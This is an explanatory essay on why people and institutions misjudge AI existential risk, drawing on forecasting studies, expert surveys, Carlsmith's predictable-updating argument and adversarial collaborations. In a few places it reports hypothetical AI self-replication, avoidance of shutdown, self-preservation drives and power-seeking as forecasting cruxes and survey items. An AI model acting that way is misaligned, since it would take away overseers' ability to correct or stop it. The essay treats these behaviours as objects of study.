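# Why people and institutions misjudge AI risk: ignorance, bias, incentives and framing

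## What misjudging AI risk means when the true risk is unknown

AI risk is the chance of severe, large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, up to and including human extinction. Specialists disagree widely about how large it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates from well-known researchers. Yann LeCun puts the risk at 0%, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton put it at around one half, and Roman Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky regard catastrophe as nearly certain. The term "p(doom)" means a person's own probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. Estimates this far apart cannot all be close to the truth, so many writers on AI suspect that people, companies and governments misjudge the risk in predictable ways.

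Nobody knows the true risk from AI, so it is hard to show that anyone has misjudged it. If a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, critics can check how many of those days were rainy. Human extinction offers no such record, and counting smaller harms does not help much. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, considers extrapolating from the deaths that AI has caused so far. There are too few for a trendline, and the resulting estimate would probably be very low and would apply to today's technology, while the worry is about future systems. There is also no standard method for estimating p(doom). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each figure reflects one person's view of how soon advanced AI will come, how hard it will be to align (to make it pursue what its makers intend) and how well governments will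 cope.

Surveying more people does not settle how large the risk is either. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The 1,321 who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with a median of about 50% from an audience at Harvard University, who answered nearly the same question before the event began. The audience had chosen to come, the wording differed slightly, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. The two medians don't show which group is wrong, or whether either is. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of humans losing control of AI systems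 vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put their conclusion from all this in their title, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that stated probabilities at least let others track who turns out to be accurate about AI progress. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt is about the level of the risk, and a judgement can be faulted without knowing that level. A doctor who prescribes without opening the patient's file has judged badly even if the patient recovers. Misjudgement here means an estimate or decision that departs, in either direction, from what the available evidence supports.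 Neither disagreement nor a bad outcome is enough to establish it.

### Belief, statement and action

What a person believes about AI risk can differ from what she says in public and from what she does. Researchers call the belief risk perception, meaning how likely and how serious she thinks the danger is. A minister may think the danger is serious but say nothing because no voter has asked about it. A company founder who talks about extinction at a conference may mean it, or may say it because it makes the product sound powerful. A public statement is therefore only evidence of what the speaker believes, and sometimes poor evidence. But nobody can observe a belief directly, so most of what is known about risk perception still comes from what people say in surveys and interviews.

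An institution such as a ministry or a company has published positions, procedures and decisions rather than a mind that holds an estimate of the risk. These can be bad even when every member judges well. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes one way this could happen. Two competing AI laboratories each have a private system that warns of danger, and each must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Each has reason to distrust the other's evidence, since a laboratory in a race might exaggerate a warning to slow its competitor. In the model, both laboratories fear losing their position, so they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action. A laboratory that discloses evidence selectively to make its warning look graver can undermine trust in the evidence the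 two share.

The result is theoretical and does not measure how often real companies fall into the trap. But it distinguishes two problems that need different remedies. If a laboratory's staff underestimate the danger, better information may help. If they estimate it correctly but would lose too much by acting alone, more information about the danger will not help, though a credible way of sharing warnings might.

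### Four tests that do not need the true value

Even when the true risk from AI is unknown, four kinds of evidence can show that someone has misjudged it, though none can establish the correct estimate. They are how well the person's forecasts of nearer events score, whether their beliefs are consistent, whether they act on what they say they believe, and whether they ignored evidence or never looked for it.

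The most familiar method is to ask people to forecast events that will be settled within a few years, then score their answers. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) on 172 questions, of which 38 now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. Progress is only one factor in the risk, and this error doesn't show that they also underestimated the risk itself, because a person can underestimate how fast AI will improve and overestimate how dangerous the improved systems will be.

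The tournament also allowed a more direct check of whether people who forecast well in the short run share a view of the long run, and they did not. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters scored almost equally well, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that present trends would continue. The scores are therefore no reason to favour the more worried group or the less worried one on extinction. More questions resolve in 2030 and may provide further evidence.

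Even when the true risk is unknown, we can check whether someone's beliefs about it are coherent, because beliefs can contradict one another whatever the truth is. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) lists several checks for AI forecasters that apply equally well to human ones. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to one. Rewording a question must not change the answer. The forecast for a quantity that can only grow, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest, must not be lower for a later year.

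Such checks can also indicate accuracy, at least for language models. Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that the models' consistency correlated with their later Brier scores, a standard measure of how far forecasts lie from what happened. Applying this result to people thinking about extinction is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

Changes in belief over time must also follow the rules of probability. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this requirement into a test that an outsider can run without knowing what the right belief would have been. When a person gives probability *p* to one answer to a yes-or-no question, the test measures her uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero when she is sure. It measures movement by squaring each change in her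 probability and adding up the squares. If she follows the rules of probability, her expected movement equals her expected reduction in uncertainty.

Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the test. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. If the first toss comes up tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it comes up heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or zero, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty, which means that on average the forecasters changed their minds more than what they had learned justified.

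The method needs a lot of movement in beliefs to work. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using its main version on data in which the squared changes add up to less than 3, and a person who goes from 5% to 10% on AI catastrophe contributes 0.0025. The method therefore can't assess someone who has stated a p(doom) only two or three times. It also can't assess someone who has answered 1% every year, or 99% every year, because a belief that never moves shows no excess movement, however badly it fits the evidence. The same person can even move too much in some cases and too little in others. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

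The gap between stated belief and conduct attracts the most public attention. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had mentioned probabilities of roughly 10–25% in interviews, yet as of early 2025 their companies were continuing development unabated. Several explanations fit. The executives may have overstated their worry, or they may believe what they said without it affecting their decisions. They may also think that others would build the same systems less carefully if they stopped, in which case their conduct is consistent with their statements. An observer needs to know a person's other beliefs and aims before calling the gap a misjudgement.

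The remaining case is evidence that people ignored or never looked for. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They seem to have formed a judgement without the relevant material, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who find the worry implausible have less reason to read about it than people who share it. Neglect counts as misjudgement only if the evidence was within reach and would have changed a fair reader's view. The survey's correlation establishes neither condition, but it can help an investigator decide where to look.

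### Carlsmith on predictable updating

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* combined the demand for coherence over time with the idea of neglected evidence. When a company releases a new AI model and people find it better than the last one, many who had not worried about AI become much more worried. Their reaction makes sense if the improvement surprised them. But if they had expected AI to improve about that much, they have learned little, and the new worry must come from something they already knew and had not used. Predictable updating in this faulty sense is a change of belief whose direction and size one could have foreseen.

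Carlsmith points out that, contrary to a common belief, a person can rationally expect her probability estimate to move in a particular direction. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect with 99% probability to become more confident. The 1% chance that her estimate falls by 99 percentage points balances the 99% chance that it rises by one. Coherence requires only that the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by probability, equal her current estimate.

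That requirement limits the chance that a coherent reasoner's estimate will rise sharply. Let *p* be her present probability of catastrophe, and let *q* be the chance that her estimate will ever reach *k* times *p*. Suppose we stop tracking the estimate when it first reaches that level. It is then at least *kp* in those cases and at least zero in all others, so its average over all cases is at least *q* × *kp*. Since that average must equal *p*, *q* cannot exceed 1/*k*. She therefore gives at most an even chance to her estimate ever doubling, and at most a one in ten chance to its growing tenfold.

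Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will arrive by some date, a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, and no chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. Her estimate of the risk is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. If the AI arrives, her estimate rises fivefold to 10%. Under the limit, a fivefold rise can have at most a one-in-five chance of happening, which is exactly the chance she gave to the AI arriving. If the AI doesn't arrive, her estimate falls to zero. Her estimate may therefore rise fivefold even though she made no mistake.

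Suppose instead that the AI arrives, is about as capable as she had imagined, and her estimate rises to 30%. A fifteenfold rise should have had at most one chance in fifteen, yet the only thing that happened was an event to which she had given one chance in five. If 30% is what the evidence supports once the AI is there, her estimate should have been 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% from the beginning. She had already accounted for the arrival, so the additional 20 points come from considerations that were available to her before it.

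Carlsmith attributes this fault to distance, because people can accept in the abstract that a powerful system is coming without feeling what its presence would mean. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". From a distance, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. If she then encountered a scary smart GPT-6, she would raise her estimate to 50%. Had she used that figure from the start, her overall estimate would have been 42%. The inconsistency would also lose her money if a bet on catastrophe could pay out. She would agree in advance that, if GPT-6 proved scary smart, she would sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, but by the time of the sale she would value the ticket at $50.

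Carlsmith argues that evidence generally tends to push people towards the truth, so someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should expect to grow less worried over time. The exception is when the danger depends on an earlier step that will probably happen, and little can be learned about the danger itself until afterwards. In an example he borrows from the researcher Katja Grace, a traveller in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, a sign one mile down will tell her so. She thinks any waterfall has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill her. Her risk of death is therefore 8%, and she should expect, with 80% probability, that it will rise to 10% when no sign appears. A sceptic about AI catastrophe who thinks advanced AI is likely is in a similar position. But the argument justifies a rise of only two percentage points in the traveller's case, not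 a jump to 50% when she sees no sign. It also fails if she could have heard how large the waterfall was from upstream.

Carlsmith concludes that he failed to meet this standard himself. In a 2021 report, he put the probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such AI exists. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that when faced with machines more intelligent than humans. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards, although the 2021 figure implied a less than 50% chance of such an increase, and he doubts that new evidence explains the change.

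The same test applies to other sceptics' numbers. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a forecasting study in which sceptics would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.0% if an evaluation group found an AI able to replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown. That is a tenfold rise, so to be consistent they had to give such a finding at most a one in ten chance. Anyone who thinks it likelier has to raise the 0.1% now or explain why the finding would matter less. The limit is strictest for extreme estimates. Carlsmith cites an estimate of one in five million from the sceptic David Thorstad, and someone who holds it can think there is at most a one in ten thousand chance that she will ever see evidence that raises it to 0.2%. The limit applies equally to pessimists. Someone 99.99% certain of doom must be about 99% sure that her estimate will never drop to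 99%.

A breach of the limit shows that an earlier estimate and a later one do not fit the evidence that arrived in between, but not which of them is wrong. Carlsmith tends to trust his later self, who has seen more, but he calls this a judgement call and gives a counterexample. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not raise her estimate today for that reason. He also warns against relying on the arithmetic when the probabilities are tiny. A sensible person might put the chance that the next president will be a potato at one in 10^50 and, a second later, at one in 10^40, and it would be silly to accuse her of a ten-billionfold error. People hold only part of what they know in mind at any moment, so their estimates vary. Above all, nobody should keep a low estimate just to look consistent, and Carlsmith advises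 people who find they were wrong to say "oops" and change their estimate.

A coherent reasoner's risk estimate will sometimes rise fivefold, so one such rise doesn't show that someone reasoned badly. If a thousand people's estimates rise together, they aren't a thousand independent pieces of evidence of bad reasoning, because the same event may have moved them all. Growing public worry after the release of a new model is therefore compatible with both good and bad reasoning. Telling which it is requires knowing what people expected beforehand, and pollsters seldom ask about that.

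### Why the cause of a belief does not settle its truth

A nervous passenger's phobia may fully explain why she thinks the plane will crash, but whether it will crash depends on the engines and the weather. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. People discussing AI risk are constantly tempted to commit it, because almost everyone with an opinion also has a motive or a temperament that could explain that opinion.

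Knowing why someone holds a belief helps a listener decide how much weight to give their word. If an executive with a large shareholding would call her company's systems safe whatever the evidence, her saying so gives the listener no reason to think them either safe or unsafe. The same goes for a researcher whose grant depends on the danger being real. A laboratory can reasonably discount a rival's alarming report because the rival would gain from a slowdown, but it cannot infer from the rival's motive that there is nothing to be alarmed about.

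Nobody can refute a view of AI risk just by explaining why people hold it. This applies to calm attributed to denial or greed as much as to concern attributed to science fiction or an anxious disposition. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a conversation in 2018 in which a worried participant would accept empirical arguments for concern but only arguments from first principles against it. He rejects this double standard, although he shares much of the concern. Anyone explaining why people misjudge AI risk therefore first has to show, on other grounds, that they do.

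### Four families of cause

The proposed causes fall into four groups. The first is ignorance and inattention, when people don't know the relevant facts or don't have time to think them through. The second is cognitive bias, in which habits of thought that work well enough in daily life mislead people about dangers that are unfamiliar or have never occurred. The third is incentives, since money, status or competitive position can make some beliefs comfortable and some decisions unattractive. The fourth is framing, which makes some features of an issue stand out and can change people's judgement without giving them new facts. All four can make people overestimate a danger as well as underestimate it.

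Strategies that wait for the danger to become obvious assume that these causes of misjudgment will weaken as AI improves. The essay *Warning shots a theory* is hopeful about this. It argues that people do care but are not paying attention or do not understand the situation, and it draws on its author's more than fifteen years of experience to report that concern keeps spreading, very fast since the start of 2026. One commenter objected that most people's beliefs about this are emotional and shift only when something visceral happens. A striking new system might well draw people's attention and stir their feelings. But the incentives to misjudge the risk could grow stronger, because the more capable AI becomes, the more a company stands to lose by holding it back.

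## The view that people do not know enough or are not paying attention

Many people who worry about AI risk believe that the public and its leaders would worry too if they knew more or paid more attention. This is the most hopeful of the four explanations, because informing people is easier than changing their habits of thought or their employers' interests. Researchers can also test it. If people disagree about AI risk because some of them lack information, their estimates should move closer together as they learn more.

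### Why informed leaders might act

Defenders of the ignorance view disagree with the common assumption that governments will do nothing about AI until a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or the attacks of 11 September 2001 forces them to. They argue that politicians could usually wait for past disasters to happen before acting, because their own lives were not plainly at stake, and that some may have preferred to wait until public anger left them no choice. But a single AI accident could kill everyone, politicians included, and a smaller one might not come first. A leader who understood this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. Their best precedent is the nuclear bomb, whose destructive power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. They add that the public often gets upset about much less important matters, and that job losses could create the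 will to restrain AI without any accident.

The nuclear precedent supports only part of this argument. The governments that understood the bomb early hurried to build it. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on the details. A leader who comes to see AI as an equally important weapon may conclude that her country must have it first. The argument also depends on leaders accepting the case once they hear it, but many well-informed people have heard it and remain unconvinced.

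This view covers both people who have never learned of a danger and people who know of it but rarely think about it. The essay *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives an example of inattention. Its author knew that a habit was unhealthy but felt fine and carried on. Then a routine blood test showed a high level of triglycerides, a type of fat, and the author changed the habit almost immediately. The essay says the danger came to feel real although the author had learned nothing new, but the high reading was new evidence that the habit was already doing harm. Striking events usually provide some new evidence as well as drawing attention to a danger, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether someone had been ignorant of the danger or had not been thinking about it.

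### How much worry a person has room for

The psychologist Elke Weber, writing about climate change in 2006, popularised the idea of a "finite pool of worry". On this view, people can worry only so much, so when their concern about one danger rises, their concern about others should fall. This would help explain why people are calm about AI, since someone worried about the rent and a war abroad would have little worry left for a danger she has never experienced.

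The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to test the idea. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Matthew Sisco and colleagues later measured attention and worry separately, and found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. Apparently, people can stop reading and talking about a danger without coming to think it is smaller. Someone who hasn't thought about AI for months may therefore still believe it is dangerous, and a pollster who asks her to name the country's most important problems will not learn this.

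Some critics of talk about extinction also assume that attention is limited, and fear that the subject distracts people from the harm AI does today, such as biased decisions and disinformation. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public assesses extreme risks, cites an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a milder position from a UK House of Lords committee, which thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, but did not rule out catastrophe.

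*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its possible benefits. The catastrophe headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks than about the existential ones.

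This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes a person worry less about bias. It also mildly supports the ignorance view, because a few headlines were enough to raise concern. But the experiments measured how individuals felt after reading headlines, not how a ministry divides its staff, money and meetings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

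The argument that talk of extinction distracts institutions from AI's present harms depends on several premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies one of them as the claim that such talk increases hype about AI and investment in it. The paper questions whether the talk causes the increase and suggests a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the interest and the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in investment, a critic would still have to show that the investment kept anyone from dealing with present harms. The paper also notes that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

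### Why institutions ignore a problem and then overreact

Institutions have limited attention too. At each meeting, a cabinet can discuss only a few of the subjects its officials know about. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. For years, only specialists and interest groups care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about the government's ability to solve it. Later they realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest fades and another issue replaces it, although the agencies and programmes created at the peak of interest often survive.

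Downs expected this cycle for problems that harm only a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and stop being exciting. AI risk fits much of this description, since few people have yet suffered serious harm from AI and many find it useful. But companies keep releasing more capable systems, and each release may bring the subject back into the news before interest has faded for long. If Downs is right, a burst of concern may achieve very little unless the government passes a law, creates an agency or sets aside a budget while people are paying attention.

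The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner explained in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) why governments respond unevenly to information. Officials receive far more signals than they can act on, so they follow a few familiar indicators and treat the rest as noise. Evidence about a neglected problem builds up without a response until an event or a campaign pushes the problem onto the agenda. The government must then deal at once with everything it had ignored, and it often does so by seizing on whichever aspect is prominent. Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in public budgets. In the US federal budget, most items change very little from year to year, a few change enormously, and moderate changes are rarer than they would be if spending followed the evidence smoothly.

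On this account, a government may do nothing about AI for years even if all its officials are competent and would be worried if they read the evidence. Its inaction is therefore only weak evidence that it considers AI safe, which agrees with the hopeful view. But a late and sudden response is likely to be badly proportioned. It may focus on whatever incident put AI on the agenda and neglect a worse danger that made no news.

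### What AI experts know about AI safety

AI experts are a useful test of the prediction that knowledge brings estimates together, because they all understand the technology but only some have read much about its dangers. For the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who answered were mostly academics, with some engineers and researchers from industry and a few safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

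Many respondents knew little about the safety terms. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The share was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) and 63% for instrumental convergence (the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying in existence, whatever their final goals are). No respondent was this unfamiliar with machine-learning algorithms. The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

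The respondents' opinions formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also wanted more powerful AI sooner. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control. They expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Those who saw AI as a tool knew less about AI safety. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

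Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The survey offers only weak support for this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (the square of the correlation).

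Self-selection could explain much of even this small correlation. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the other groups. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate the risks, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people from industry. People often go into safety research because they are already worried, and then learn its vocabulary on the job. A small group like this can produce a correlation in the whole sample even if reading about AI safety changes nobody's mind. Nine in ten people Field contacted did not reply, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

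Experts can also accept an idea without being familiar with the term for it. Although 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in seven accepted a central part of the idea without knowing the term well. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than the others about machine learning as engineers practise it, so the survey does not show that the sceptics were simply less knowledgeable.

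Field also tried to change the experts' minds. Each read one of four texts, chosen at random: a passage on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a general warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner or, for comparison, a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and very different texts had similar effects. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result doesn't support the idea that a short text is enough to persuade an expert, but it doesn't rule out that more reading would work.

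### How a public talk moved newcomers

An evening's discussion had a clearer effect on the Harvard audience described in the previous section. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event.

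How much people changed their estimates of the risk depended on how much they had already heard about the arguments. Of the 15 who knew a little, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 percentage points. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised their estimate, and the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This is roughly what the ignorance view predicts, since people with less to learn changed their minds less.

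But the event did not bring the groups closer together. Before it, familiarity with the arguments did not correlate significantly with the estimates, unlike in Field's survey, where experts who were familiar with the arguments were more worried. After it, the people who had known less beforehand gave higher estimates than those who had known more. The people who had known less also gained the most confidence in their answers.

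This result has several limitations. Some in this self-selected audience may have felt pressure to give the answers the speaker, one of the study's authors, wanted. The second survey came straight after the discussion, so we can't know from it whether the new estimates lasted a week. The study also had no comparison group that heard an equally able sceptic. People who know little about a subject may well move towards whichever expert they have just heard, and if so, their movement would be weak evidence about whether their first estimate was a mistake.

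### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the worried

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute gave people on both sides much more time to learn from each other through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the institute published in 2024. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants.

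Over the eight-week project, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read a series of essays that makes the case for concern, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Participants also argued on an online forum.

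The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The table gives the answers to this and some related questions.

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
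| The same, median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| The same, mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| The same, mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 (median) | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (median) | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years (median) | 30% | 40% |
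| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future (median) | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the two groups' median estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. Nearly all of this came from the concerned group, in which six people lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were responding to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of a point in the debate (how often other species died out after humans arose), so argument was not the main reason for the change. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs.

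To test whether the two groups had changed their views so little because they had talked past each other, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics thought too many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for alarm was mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported that the concerned participants thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem and that competition would make developers careless. Someone can summarise an argument well without appreciating its strength, and a few participants did complain that the other side misunderstood them. But both groups had plainly heard the arguments, so simple ignorance can't explain why they still disagreed.

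### Why the next few years may not settle it

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their view of the risk by 2100. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best, mentioned in the previous section, was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find an AI able to replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5. A series of escalating accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would have raised the sceptics' median estimate only from 0.10% to 0.25%.

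The rule of coherence that limits predictable updating also makes better cruxes hard to find. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both see a one-in-five chance that METR will find the dangerous ability. If it does, the worried forecaster will move to 45% and the sceptic to 5%. If it doesn't, they will move to 20% and 0%. Both are coherent, since 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 20 = 25 and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1. The gap between them is now 24 points and will become either 40 or 20, so its expected size is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24, the same as now.

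The result is the same for any numbers, provided that the two agree on how likely the finding is and the sceptic never becomes the more worried of the two. Coherent people can therefore expect future evidence to bring them closer together only if they disagree about what that evidence will be. In the institute's earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future of AI but disagreed about extinction, so they had little reason to expect the next few years to reconcile them. Particular events could still narrow the gap a great deal, or widen it.

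Many cruxes that mattered to one group did not matter much to the other. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go. The sceptics wanted to see whether anyone developed lethal new technologies with AI, or whether an AI tried to gain power in a harmful way. Members of both groups would also have changed their estimates considerably if their own peers did. The researchers think this is most likely because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though people may also simply follow their group.

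The two groups' numbers rested on different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many of the large mammals on most continents died out after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned participants also trusted long chains of theoretical reasoning more than the sceptics did. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the summary that the institute published with the report, adds that the groups may have differed in personality. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines.

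The study was small, and the institute had chosen people because they disagreed strongly, so we can't infer from the result how ordinary people would respond to eight weeks of argument. The focus on extinction and near-total collapse may also have made the groups look further apart than they were. In a comment on the summary, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. The participants agreed much more closely about severe harm over the next thousand years, as the table shows. The forecasts date from spring 2023, so both groups may hold different views today.

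Stubborn disagreement also occurs in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* gathered the experiences of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many came away with a better idea of where it applied. The small change in beliefs in the institute's study may therefore have more to do with how experts with settled opinions usually behave than with AI.

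### Where the arguments part

If optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly because they had different information, they should often contradict each other about facts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such contradictions in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. They used several language models to split each guest's statements about AI risk into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. The models then sorted the premises into five types: claims about present facts, forecasts, beliefs about what causes what, definitions and values.

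On existential risk, the researchers found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. For those pairs, they looked for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. Beliefs about causes made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, present facts 19.0% and values 11.1%. Facts made up a larger share, 38.6%, of the premises in the arguments compared, so the guests often talked about facts but seldom disagreed about them.

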